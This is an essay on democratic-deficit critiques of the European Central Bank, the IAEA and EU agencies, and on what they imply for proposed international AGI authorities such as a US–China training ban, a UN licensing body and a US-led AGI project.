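# What democratic-deficit critiques of the European Central Bank, the IAEA and EU agencies imply for an international AGI authority

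## Treaty bodies, independence and the meaning of a democratic deficit

In November 2010 the European Central Bank (ECB), whose leaders are unelected, sent Ireland's elected government a secret letter about the emergency loans that were keeping Irish banks open. Jean-Claude Trichet, the ECB's president, told Brian Lenihan, the finance minister, that further loans depended on a written commitment to steps including requesting an international rescue, cutting the budget deficit and restructuring the banks.

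The ECB is a treaty body, meaning that governments created it by agreement and gave it powers of its own. Several proposals would create such a body for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. The proposed bodies, called AGI authorities here, would license, limit, verify, own or run the development of AGI. None exists yet, but the ECB, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the agencies of the European Union (EU) have worked at a distance from voters for decades, and critics have objected to that distance for much of that time.

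A "democratic deficit" is the gap between the public power a body exercises and the control that citizens have over it through elections and parliaments. According to Högenauer and Howarth (2019), in *The democratic deficit and European Central Bank crisis monetary policies*, critics see one in the EU because the European Parliament and the national parliaments look too weak in a range of policy areas, and because a great deal of power has gone to agencies even further removed from any parliament. The political theorist Robert Dahl (1999) went further in *Can international organizations be democratic?*, arguing that they cannot. Others, including the political scientists Giandomenico Majone and Andrew Moravcsik, deny that distance from electoral politics is a defect when the task is technical and the mandate narrow.

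### How power reaches a treaty body

In a parliamentary democracy, voters hand power to representatives, who hand most of it to a cabinet of ministers, who pass parts of it on to civil servants and more or less independent agencies. Each step is a delegation, a transfer of decision-making power with or without conditions. Mark Bovens observes in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that political accountability runs along the same chain in the opposite direction. The agency answers to the minister, the minister to parliament, and the members of parliament to the voters at the next election.

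A treaty lengthens this chain and slightly weakens each link. Suppose that Irish voters dislike what the ECB is doing. They can vote against their government, but a general election is also about hospitals, taxes and housing, and central banking seldom decides the result. Their parliament had a say when Ireland joined the euro, but parliaments can mostly only accept or reject a finished treaty. Their government negotiated the treaty with other governments and cannot rewrite it alone.

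The Irish government's remaining influence over the ECB is a small share in choosing its leaders. According to the Council of the EU's *Appointment of the European Central Bank executive board*, a candidate needs the support of at least 16 of the 21 euro countries, representing at least 65% of the euro area's population. Even if all Irish voters agreed, they would therefore control only one of 21 national votes, and could use it only when a seat fell vacant. They also elect members of the European Parliament, which is a more direct route to the bank, but the Parliament only gives an opinion on appointments and cannot veto them.

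Two legal devices can increase the distance further. Insulation protects a body from instruction, dismissal or budget pressure by elected officials. Entrenchment places a body's powers in a treaty or constitution, so that an ordinary majority cannot change them. The ECB has both, but either can exist alone. A national central bank under an ordinary statute can be thoroughly insulated, though parliament can end that insulation by amending the statute. Governments could also entrench an organisation in a treaty and still give its board members regular instructions.

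### The ECB, the IAEA and the EU agencies

The ECB runs monetary policy for the euro area. Its main decision-making body, the Governing Council, sets interest rates and consists of the six members of the bank's Executive Board and the governors of the euro area's 21 national central banks (ECB, *Governing Council*). The mandate set by the bank's founding law puts price stability first. The bank may support the EU's general economic policies only where doing so does not endanger price stability.

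Article 7 of the European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016) forbids the ECB, the national central banks and everyone on their decision-making bodies to seek or take instructions from any government, EU institution or other body. Governments promise not to try to influence them. The governor of Ireland's central bank, for example, sits on the Governing Council, but the Irish government may not tell the governor how to vote. Executive Board members serve a single eight-year term, which removes the temptation to please whoever controls reappointment. The EU's Court of Justice can force a member to retire for serious misconduct or inability to do the job, but only if the Governing Council or the Executive Board asks it to, so no elected politician can start the process. Politicians can't apply pressure through funding either, because the ECB's budget is separate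 from the EU's and its capital comes from the national central banks, as the ECB points out in *Independence*. In *Two sides of the same coin?*, a study for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, Braun (2017) judged the ECB to be the most independent of the world's leading central banks.

The bank's independence is also entrenched, because its Statute is a protocol to the EU treaties and has the same legal rank. The monetary chapter in Part Three of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, amend certain articles of the Statute by ordinary legislation, including those on statistics, credit operations, minimum reserves and payment systems. They cannot use this route to change the provisions that set the bank's purpose and protect its independence, including the price-stability objective,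 the ban on instructions, the make-up of the Governing Council and the rules on dismissal.

The IAEA promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and runs safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks to verify that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Under the IAEA's Statute, every member state has one vote in the General Conference, which meets each year, approves the budget and elects part of the Board of Governors. The 35-state Board carries out the agency's functions and appoints a Director General, with the Conference's approval, to head the staff for four years. The Statute puts the Director General "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board, a phrase with no counterpart in the ECB's founding law. Yet the same article bars the Director General and the staff from taking instructions from any source outside the agency, so governments can direct the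 Director General collectively through the Board but not individually.

A dispute in late 2026 showed how much discretion this leaves. In November the Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that he planned to appoint Alexey Ferapontov, the deputy head of Russia's nuclear regulator, as one of his own deputies. Ukraine had sanctioned Ferapontov over Russia's takeover of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, and its foreign minister called the choice unacceptable. But the agency's rules give the Director General the authority to appoint staff (ABC News, *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post*, 2026). By early December the EU had also objected, and the appointment still stood (Digges, *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry*, 2026). Both sides appealed to the principle of independence. Grossi argued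 that international civil servants act independently of their governments, while Ukraine argued that this appointment breached the agency's requirement of independence.

EU agencies are the most varied group. The European Environment Agency gathers environmental data, while the EU Intellectual Property Office registers trade marks. Such agencies have their own legal personality, but their powers come from ordinary EU legislation rather than the treaties. Typically, the European Commission proposes a founding regulation, and the Parliament and the Council adopt it. They can later use the same procedure to widen or narrow the agency's powers or close it down. National governments usually hold most of the seats on the management board. The director's independence from political pressure depends on the agency's regulation.

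The ECB is both entrenched and strongly insulated. EU agencies have varying degrees of insulation and no comparable entrenchment. The IAEA is harder to classify. Its powers are entrenched, because amending its Statute takes a two-thirds vote of the Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members, although a member can leave by written notice. Its staff have some insulation, but the organisation as a whole mainly serves its member governments. They fill both of its political organs, and its safeguards rest largely on agreements that states have chosen to make. Proposals that promise an "independent" body usually cover only who may instruct it. The founders of an AGI authority would also have to decide, as a separate matter, who may rewrite its charter.

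### What accountability consists of

Defenders of independent bodies commonly reply that the bodies are accountable even if nobody can give them orders. Whether that is right depends on what the word means, and Bovens complains that it has become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His own definition is deliberately narrow. Accountability is a relationship between an actor, such as a central bank, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. It has three parts:

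- **Information.** The actor has an obligation to tell the forum what it did and to explain and justify it.
- **Questioning.** The forum can interrogate the actor, challenge the information and pass judgement on the conduct.
- **Consequences.** The actor may suffer, or benefit, as a result of that judgement.

Scholars have argued about whether the last part, the possibility of consequences, belongs in the definition. Bovens includes it because it separates being held to account from merely providing information. A minister who survives a hostile hearing has still been held to account, because the hearing could have ended in resignation. Bovens also prefers "consequences" to "sanctions", since an ombudsman who cannot punish anybody may still obtain redress, and public disgrace can end a career without any formal penalty. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. Auditors,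 for example, often expose waste and leave parliament to act.

The definition excludes several things that institutions often count as accountability. Publishing documents does not qualify by itself, because no particular forum has to examine them. Consulting the public does not qualify either, because it gathers opinions before a decision, whereas accountability concerns past conduct. Control can also fall outside the definition, since a government can cut an agency's budget without ever requiring the agency to explain anything.

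The ECB does well on the first two parts. Its president appears every quarter before the European Parliament's economic committee, members of the Parliament can send written questions, and both institutions publish the replies, as the ECB's *Accountability* describes. The bank also publishes an account of each monetary policy meeting four weeks afterwards. It does less well on consequences, because the Parliament cannot dismiss the president, withhold the bank's money or change its mandate by ordinary law. Braun concludes that the arrangement amounts to answerability rather than democratic control. The hearings probably still qualify as accountability on Bovens's generous reading, which counts damage to a reputation as a consequence. They do not qualify if consequences must be able to change who holds an office or what the office may do. Courts are a separate forum and their judgements bind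 the bank, but they review whether a decision was lawful rather than whether it was wise.

Outsiders also struggle to work out whom to hold responsible when many people contribute to a decision, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Emergency loans like those in Ireland are an example. The national central bank lends the money, while the ECB's Governing Council can object to the lending or restrict it. The Council now has 27 members, and its Statute makes the proceedings of its meetings confidential.

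The IAEA's Board can question the Director General and has real authority over the office, so the Director General is accountable to it. The weakness is that the Board consists of governments. A citizen benefits from this accountability only if their own government has a seat, cares about the matter and is itself answerable to voters, and many of the agency's members are not democracies.

### Three complaints under one name

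Much of the confusion over democratic deficits comes from treating complaints with different causes as if they were the same. The broadest complaint is that citizens cannot control the body because of long chains of delegation, insulation and entrenchment. It would apply even if every member state had an equal vote and every meeting were televised.

A different complaint is that some states have less say than others. On the ECB's Governing Council, the six Executive Board members always vote, while the 21 national governors share 15 votes in rotation. The Statute ranks countries mainly by the size of their economies. Governors from the top five share four votes, so each votes 80% of the time, while the other sixteen share eleven and each vote about 69% of the time. In the IAEA, the outgoing Board designates the members most advanced in nuclear technology for seats on the next Board, and the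 remaining states compete for election. These are grievances between governments, and resolving them would not necessarily help citizens. Strict equality on the Governing Council could even be less democratic by one measure, because the governor from Malta, a country of roughly half a million people, would have the same vote as the governor from Germany, which has more than 80 million.

The remaining complaint is that outsiders cannot see what the body does. Secrecy makes the other problems harder to detect, but lifting it does not solve them. The ECB's *Irish letters* records that the bank published the letter to Lenihan in November 2014, after the European Ombudsman had asked it to reconsider its refusal to release it. By then Lenihan had died and Trichet had left office, so the information came four years too late for Irish voters to act on it.

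These complaints are separate, so one may apply to a body when another does not. An agency that depends on powerful states for its budget and access is weak by any ordinary standard, yet voters in most of its member countries may have no way to influence it. For an AGI authority, a fairer distribution of votes or a generous publication policy would therefore not answer the complaint about control. The following sections examine these complaints one mechanism at a time: how governments grant and change a body's powers, how the body uses them, and who can review its decisions, question it, vote on its decisions and see its information.

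## Proposals for an international AGI authority and who would control it

An international body could inspect AGI development, license it or build AGI itself. An inspectorate would check what companies and governments do with their computers and report its findings, leaving governments to decide on a response. A licensing body would decide who may train which AI systems and forbid all other training. A builder would develop AGI and keep others from competing. Control of the body matters more as its task grows, because someone who captures an inspectorate can suppress a report, whereas someone who captures the builder has AGI.

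Three detailed designs cover this range, and each relies on inspection or monitoring to enforce its rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would forbid the training of very powerful AI systems. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a body under the United Nations that would license AGI development and coordinate research. Under the plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), a group of countries led by the US would build AGI together.

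| | US–China coalition | IAIGO | "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Forbid large training runs and inspect for violations | License AGI development and coordinate research | Build AGI and restrict rival projects |
| Who picks the leadership | The US and China, by consensus | An assembly elects the executive council, whose leadership rotates | No head named; investing countries sit on a board |
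| Who votes | The US and China | Countries, companies and civil society groups | Countries, in proportion to equity |
| Who can overrule it | The US or China, by veto | A tribunal of nine judges | No outside body |
| How it ends | No end date | Periodic reviews, no end date | New terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 |

### A ban run by the United States and China

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades.

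The treaty would limit training, the computing process that gives an AI system its abilities. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need permission, and smaller runs would not. The ceiling is low, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking these chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection.

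An Executive Council would govern the coalition. Its initial members would be the US and China, which could admit others. A Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections, keep a list of permitted training methods and propose changes to the limits. The Council would appoint the body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall them. The Council would need consensus to act, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General could tighten the compute limits or widen the ban on research without prior approval, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

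Suppose Brazil had signed the treaty and a university there wanted to train a medium-sized model. Inspectors from the US and China would both have to be present at the computing facility and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. Brazil could ask for a change in the rules, and the Council might invite it to a debate, but Brazil would have no vote.

Scher and colleagues say the Council is modelled on the IAEA's Board of Governors. The resemblance is loose, because the IAEA's Board is much larger and shares power with a conference of all member states. The Council would set the budget alone, and no wider assembly could outvote it.

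The consensus rule would also let the two founders, the US and China, block inspections of their own territory. A challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, needs the consensus of the Council, and the draft does not exclude the suspected country from that decision. Brazil could not stop the Council from ordering an inspection in Brazil. The drafters expect the US and China to watch each other mainly through their own intelligence services. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments.

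Calling this body independent would be misleading, because its Director-General would be far more exposed to pressure from the American and Chinese governments than the president of the ECB is to pressure from any government. It would be almost completely insulated from everyone else, since no other government could instruct it, dismiss its head or cut its budget. American voters would have some influence through their president. Chinese citizens, who do not choose their leaders in competitive elections, would have much less, and the voters of other countries would have hardly any.

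The paper defends the two-member Council on the grounds that no agreement could work without both countries and that a small number of decision-makers can adapt the rules quickly. It acknowledges that governments could abuse parts of the system, including the central control of chips, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers, and suggests narrow powers, multilateral controls and transparency as safeguards. But it argues that the present course is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it.

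If their forecast is right, this is a good reason to prefer the treaty to a race, but it gives the other signatories no more say over the rules. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and it still did not exist when they published the agreement in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on AI safety and ethics.

### A licensing body under the United Nations

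Joel Christoph, a researcher at the European University Institute, wrote his proposal for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. His proposed International AI Governance Organization would enforce a worldwide moratorium on unauthorised AGI development. It would license and inspect large computing facilities and cut off computing power to violators. It would also oversee the distribution of the benefits and coordinate an international research programme, which would make it partly a builder. Christoph defines AGI a little more loosely than most, as AI that performs intellectual tasks at or above human level across multiple domains.

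All member states would sit in a General Assembly with companies and civil society organisations. Each country with advanced AI would get 100 votes, plus more based on its technological contributions. Each middle-tier country would get 50, plus more based on its population, and each remaining country would get 25. Companies and civil society groups would share 200 votes. Critical decisions would need two-thirds of the weighted votes.

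These numbers favour small countries more than they seem to. If ten AI powers were in the top tier, 40 countries in the middle and 143 at the bottom, there would be 6,775 base votes, including the 200 for companies and civil society. The top tier would hold about 15% of them and the bottom tier about 53%. The balance would depend on the additional votes, which Christoph describes only in outline. A modest number would leave the US and China easy to outvote, which would give them a reason not to join, while a large number would make the bottom tier irrelevant.

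Another rule, meant to prevent domination, bars any member or coalition from exercising more than 40% of the voting power. This is hard to apply because any group of members that votes together could count as a coalition, and a group limited to 40% can't form a simple majority, let alone a two-thirds one. Christoph presumably means standing blocs, such as military alliances, rather than all members who happen to agree on a proposal. A treaty would have to define the difference, and governments would then have an incentive to hide their alliances.

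The Assembly would elect an Executive Council of leading AI nations, company leaders and rotating members from other regions. Members would serve three-year terms, no more than two in a row, and nobody would have a veto. In an emergency, the Council could shut down dangerous AI systems and restrict computing worldwide. The report contains two versions of this power. In one, the Council's chair and two deputies can act, and the full Council reviews the decision within 48 hours. Three people could therefore stop much of the world's computing. In the other version, two-thirds of the available members must agree, and the review can take seven days.

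Unlike the other two designs, IAIGO has a court, whose nine judges would serve six-year terms, hear appeals and settle fundamental disputes. But IAIGO would rely on the UN Security Council to act against states that defy it, and the US, China, Russia, France and Britain each have a veto there. Christoph gives no state a veto in IAIGO's own Council, but any of these five could still use its Security Council veto to block enforcement against itself.

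Christoph sees legitimacy mainly as a matter of participation. He warns that the absence of major powers would undermine the organisation's legitimacy, and he considers the involvement of citizens and civil society essential to it. He therefore adds a Global Citizens' Forum, whose members would be elected regionally or nominated by civil society groups. The forum would only advise, and it could neither require the Council to explain itself nor impose consequences on it, so it would not provide accountability under the definition Bovens uses.

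Companies would have much firmer rights, including votes in the Assembly and seats on the Council. Private partnerships would also supply a quarter of the initial operating budget. Christoph lists capture by powerful technology corporations as one way the organisation could fail. His remedies are to rotate oversight staff, forbid conflicts of interest and set up a watchdog committee. These address covert influence but do little about the influence that the charter itself would grant to companies.

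### A project to build AGI

William MacAskill, a philosopher, wrote the plan for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He named the plan after Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that Intelsat's member states voted in proportion to their use of the system. Under MacAskill's demanding definition, AGI must do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans, whatever their expertise.

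The project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because the supply of advanced chips depends on them. The founders would hire one or more AI companies to do the work and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Other countries, including China, could join later.

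Members would need the project's approval to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP outside it. This limit is a thousand times the ceiling in the US–China treaty. Countries that stayed out but respected the limit would be "in good standing" and would receive some equity and access to AI products. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade.

Votes would follow equity, which Forethought divides as follows:

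- The US holds 52%.
- The other eight founders hold 15% between them.
- Countries in good standing receive 10%, half of it in equal shares and half by population.
- The remaining 23% is for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries can vote.

A board of governors would represent every country with more than 1% of the investment. Even if governments bought the whole 23%, at most 22 could pass that threshold, so the large majority of countries would have no seat.

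Most decisions need only a simple majority, which the US would hold on its own. MacAskill intends this. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over relatively few decisions while the US runs the project from day to day. MacAskill thinks the US would not join on worse terms, and that a project without the US would fail.

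Major decisions need two-thirds of the vote and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. They include the choice of company, limits on the values that developers give the AI, the deployment of models, enforcement and amendments to the treaty. They do not include changing the limit on training runs or approving a member's run above it. Unless the board decided otherwise, the US could therefore refuse a German application and approve an American one by its own vote. The American developer would still have to accept checks that its model could not meaningfully automate AI research. But if the developer broke the rules, the US could block enforcement, which needs two-thirds of the vote, because the other members hold at most 48%.

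### Whether the US could take major decisions alone

If all the equity counts, the US is about 15 percentage points short of the two-thirds it needs for a major decision. The nine founders together hold 67%, which is just enough if they all agree. The founders other than the US hold nearly 2% each on average, so losing even one of average size would leave the rest needing outside votes. Separately, six of the nine founders must consent to a major decision, so any four could block it, however little equity they held.

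The US could meet the two-thirds bar without any other country's votes if companies bought equity and their non-voting shares were left out of the count. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77 of the original 100 points would remain. The US would hold 52 of the 77, or 67.5%, which is above the required 66.7%. The agreement of six founders would then be the only voting check left.

This result holds only if companies buy at least 22 of the 23 points. If governments bought just two, the US share would fall to 52 out of 79, or 65.8%. It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing would carry votes. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that countries outside the project would hold equity without votes. If none of that 10% counted either, companies would need to buy only 12 points for the US to reach two-thirds.

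| Equity that counts toward the total | Points | US share | Two-thirds reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' equity | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The same problem could arise on the first day, because the 23% goes on sale in stages. If unsold equity does not count, the US would start above the threshold and fall below it only as other governments bought in.

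The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix makes vote share proportional to equity, gives companies no votes and requires two-thirds of vote share for major decisions. It does not specify whether equity without votes counts toward the total, and it omits the essay's requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree. Under the treaty text alone, a US with 52 of 77 voting points could amend the treaty without any other country's consent. The omission is probably an oversight, as MacAskill presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. But it matters because the founders' agreement is the main protection for America's partners, and the treaty would bind governments while the accompanying essay would not.

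The plan also includes physical checks. Half of the data centres would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and divide them among the founders so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed. These measures might restrain the US better than any voting rule, because they would work even if it ignored the treaty. However, the draft treaty includes only the division of computing power. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill concedes that the US might well reject the kill switches. He mentions a milder alternative, in which each founder would own a share of the chips and could destroy only its own.

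### The case for leaving most people out

MacAskill calls the group of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and says he is not happy about it. But he argues that such a group may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control, when the alternative is for one country to decide everything. He has also become more hesitant about the idea, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe.

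Control of an AGI project would matter more than control of a satellite network. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government. The project's board would decide what values and instructions the AGI followed. If the AGI then rapidly improved itself into superintelligence, the project could gain too large an economic and military lead for anyone else to resist it. The note presents this only as a possibility, but if it happened, the world would be governed under a voting formula designed for a research project.

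The note favours a coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes, under an arrangement that expires, rather than giving everyone a vote. Weighting stops about a hundred small countries from each having at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the US. Fixed shares stop a country from gaining power by rapidly increasing its population, which might become easy if digital minds counted as citizens. The expiry date postpones a permanent settlement until people have had more time, and AI's help, to think about it.

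The argument against global democracy is more contentious. One reason is that the US would be unlikely to accept such a loss of power and might go ahead alone. Another is public support for authoritarian rule. The note cites a survey in which 64% of respondents across 24 countries approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

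The note also compares orders of magnitude. Moving from one person in charge to a hundred million people with representation multiplies the number represented by 10⁸, whereas moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. This comparison is reasonable for thinking about the diversity of moral views in a government, because the first hundred million people probably hold most of the views that the next few billion would bring, but it is a poor way to think about consent. The nine founding countries have roughly 760 million people, less than a tenth of humanity. A Nigerian who had no say over the AGI project would still have reason to object, even if the excluded amounted to only one order of magnitude.

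### Where governments and companies stood in late 2026

None of the main proposals that governments, the UN and AI companies made in November 2026 would create an insulated authority. UN Secretary-General António Guterres came closest. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged UN member states to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

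The next day Guterres told the Security Council that the companies that build AI must be accountable, and he compared them with the makers of aircraft and medicines. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "power on this scale cannot go unaccountable". The same could be said of whoever oversees the companies. Guterres left it to the governments that would negotiate the framework to choose the overseers and decide who could dismiss them. His term ends in December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so he will not be there to press them.

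The UN's existing AI bodies have far less power than any of the three designs. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, companies and researchers, held its first session in Geneva in July. In a preliminary report presented the same day, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) covered both events). The Dialogue discusses policy and the panel assesses evidence, but neither licenses or forbids anything.

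France had taken a different approach with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but the US and China did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. It also states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). That points toward cooperation between existing institutions rather than a single powerful authority.

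Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX wanted to slow AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In September President Trump had gathered top executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation.

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for legislation that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training runs. At the end of that month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree among themselves to limit how far their systems may surpass human ability, and raise those limits only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

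## The case for insulation and the conditions it rests on

The best-known arguments for an insulated international body come from Majone and Moravcsik, who were defending the EU. Both supported insulation only for certain kinds of decision.

### Promises that politicians struggle to keep

Most governments want low inflation in the long run, but a government facing an election gains from cheap credit now. Businesses and unions know this, so they raise prices and wages in advance, and the country gets inflation without much growth. Majone (1998) argued in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* that independent agencies are a response to this lack of credibility. Their officials do not depend on the next election, so people can believe their promises to hold a policy steady.

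A promise to limit AI training would have the same weakness. A government might mean it when it signs, then relax the limit two years later because a domestic company wants an exemption or a rival government seems to be pulling ahead. The rival would expect this and have less reason to keep its own promise. If neither government could relax the limit alone, each could trust the other more.

Majone also argues that regulation should correct market failures and so make some people better off and nobody worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. A common safety standard for electrical goods comes close to this. Finding a good standard takes engineering expertise, and a parliamentary majority might bend it to favour its own manufacturers at the minority's expense. Majone concludes that majority voting would make such policies worse and, in the end, less legitimate.

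He still wanted agencies to be subject to control. Legislatures would set their objectives and procedures, appoint their leaders and control their budgets. Agencies would have to give reasons for their decisions, so that judges and the public could challenge them. He called the EU's democratic deficit "democratically justified", because European voters wanted economic integration but kept their political loyalty for the nation state. He argued that keeping party politics out of European regulation let them have both.

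Moravcsik's *In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'* (2002) begins with how little the EU can do. It had no army or police, employed fewer people than a modest European city, and could spend at most about 1.3% of the region's GDP. Ordinary legislation needed between 74% and 100% of the weighted votes of national governments, and treaty changes needed unanimity. Voters could influence the EU through the European Parliament and, more importantly, through their elected national governments.

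In his view, the EU looks undemocratic because it specialises in tasks that national democracies also keep away from elections, such as central banking, constitutional adjudication and technical administration. He gives three reasons for this. Most citizens sensibly decline to become experts in subjects like drug approval. Minorities need courts that a majority cannot overrule. And open politics often favours small groups with a lot at stake, such as a protected industry, over the millions of consumers who each lose a little.

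Moravcsik's argument depends on elected governments supervising the body, so it is harder to apply to an AGI authority than Majone's. *A comment on Dahl's skepticism*, an economist's reply to Dahl, notes that the members of an international organisation are usually not all democracies. In the US–China coalition, one of the two supervising governments would not be a democracy. After extending his framework to other international bodies, Moravcsik (2004) himself warned, in *Is there a ‘Democratic Deficit’ in World Politics?*, against hastily generalising his favourable verdict on the EU.

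### What voters would choose if anyone asked them

Follesdal and Hix (2006), in *Why There is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, accept much of this. They agree that experts may settle questions on which nobody loses, and they think EU policy may well be close to what the average European voter wants. But they object that voters work out what they want by hearing rival parties argue, and the EU has no contest between a government and an opposition that wants to replace it. Officials who try to give voters what they want therefore have to guess what voters would want after such a contest.

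Moravcsik claims that voters care little about what the EU does. In 2002 he listed the five issues that mattered most to voters in most west European countries (health care, education, law and order, pensions and social security, and taxation) and noted that none was mainly an EU responsibility. Follesdal and Hix reply that an issue often becomes important to voters because parties fight over it. If so, insulation may contribute to the apathy used to justify it.

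Critics also doubt that good results are enough. A benevolent ruler may govern well, but the subjects cannot reliably ensure that the next one will. Without an opposition, citizens who dislike a policy cannot easily vote for a different one, so they turn against the whole institution. Under an AGI authority, someone who thought the limit on training was too strict might only be able to support a party that wanted to leave the treaty.

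Moravcsik can answer that elections have failings too, including frequent capture by lobbies. But Follesdal and Hix point out that regulators are also prone to capture, because the companies they regulate lobby them heavily. With AI, regulatory capture seems at least as serious a worry as capture through elections. Few people outside the leading AI companies understand the most advanced systems, so an authority would probably hire from those companies and depend on them for information.

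Dahl's objection is broader. In *Can international organizations be democratic?* he observed that citizens of democracies already find it very hard to control their own government's foreign policy, and he saw no reason to think that citizens of many countries could jointly control an international body any better. He preferred to call these bodies bureaucratic bargaining systems and wanted citizens to be wary of delegating power to them.

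Moravcsik replies that critics should compare international bodies with democracies as they are, with their inattentive voters and independent agencies, and that a body which does about as well as the national systems it replaces deserves the benefit of the doubt. This is a good answer to critics who measure the EU against an ideal parliament, but a weaker one to Dahl, who was already comparing international bodies with real and imperfect national governments. Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether to call such bodies democratic, which matters in practice because the founders of an undemocratic body have to show that what it achieves is worth the loss of control. The economist Rodrik (2018) proposes a similar test in *How Democratic Is the Euro?*, arguing that democracies should delegate only when doing so truly improves their long-term performance.

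Fritz Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999) distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy that help sort these arguments. A government has input legitimacy when citizens take part in its decisions, and output legitimacy when it solves their problems. The defence of insulated bodies relies heavily on output legitimacy, so its strength depends on those bodies producing good results that citizens can see.

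### Four conditions for insulation

The defenders' own arguments imply at least four conditions that a decision should meet before governments hand it to an insulated body.

**The mandate is narrow.** Majone wrote in 1996 that doubts about the legitimacy of unelected bodies grow in direct proportion to their role. Moravcsik's defence of the EU likewise relies on the long list of things the EU cannot do.

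**There are few winners and losers.** This condition follows from Majone's point about Pareto improvements, although few real decisions meet it perfectly. Follesdal and Hix place policies on a scale, with technical product standards and court rulings on property at one end, where there are few correct answers. Interest rates and competition policy come next, followed by most regulation of the single market, which helps exporters and hurts firms that had a protected home market. Spending is at the far end. Central banking, the usual model for an insulated body, is therefore some way from the end where insulation is easiest to justify.

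**Outsiders can measure the results.** Majone, in *From Regulatory State to a Democratic Default* (2014), recalled that he had once thought the ECB's legitimacy problems manageable because anyone could judge its performance by the published inflation figures. The European Commission was harder to judge because it had so many jobs.

**Elected politicians can take the power back.** Majone thought that overriding an agency should be neither too easy nor too difficult. If it is too easy, the agency is not independent and its promises are not credible, but if it is nearly impossible, the agency loses legitimacy. He liked Germany's merger rules. The economics minister could approve a merger that the Cartel Office had forbidden, but only publicly and after obtaining the opinion of another independent body, the Monopoly Commission, and ministers rarely did so.

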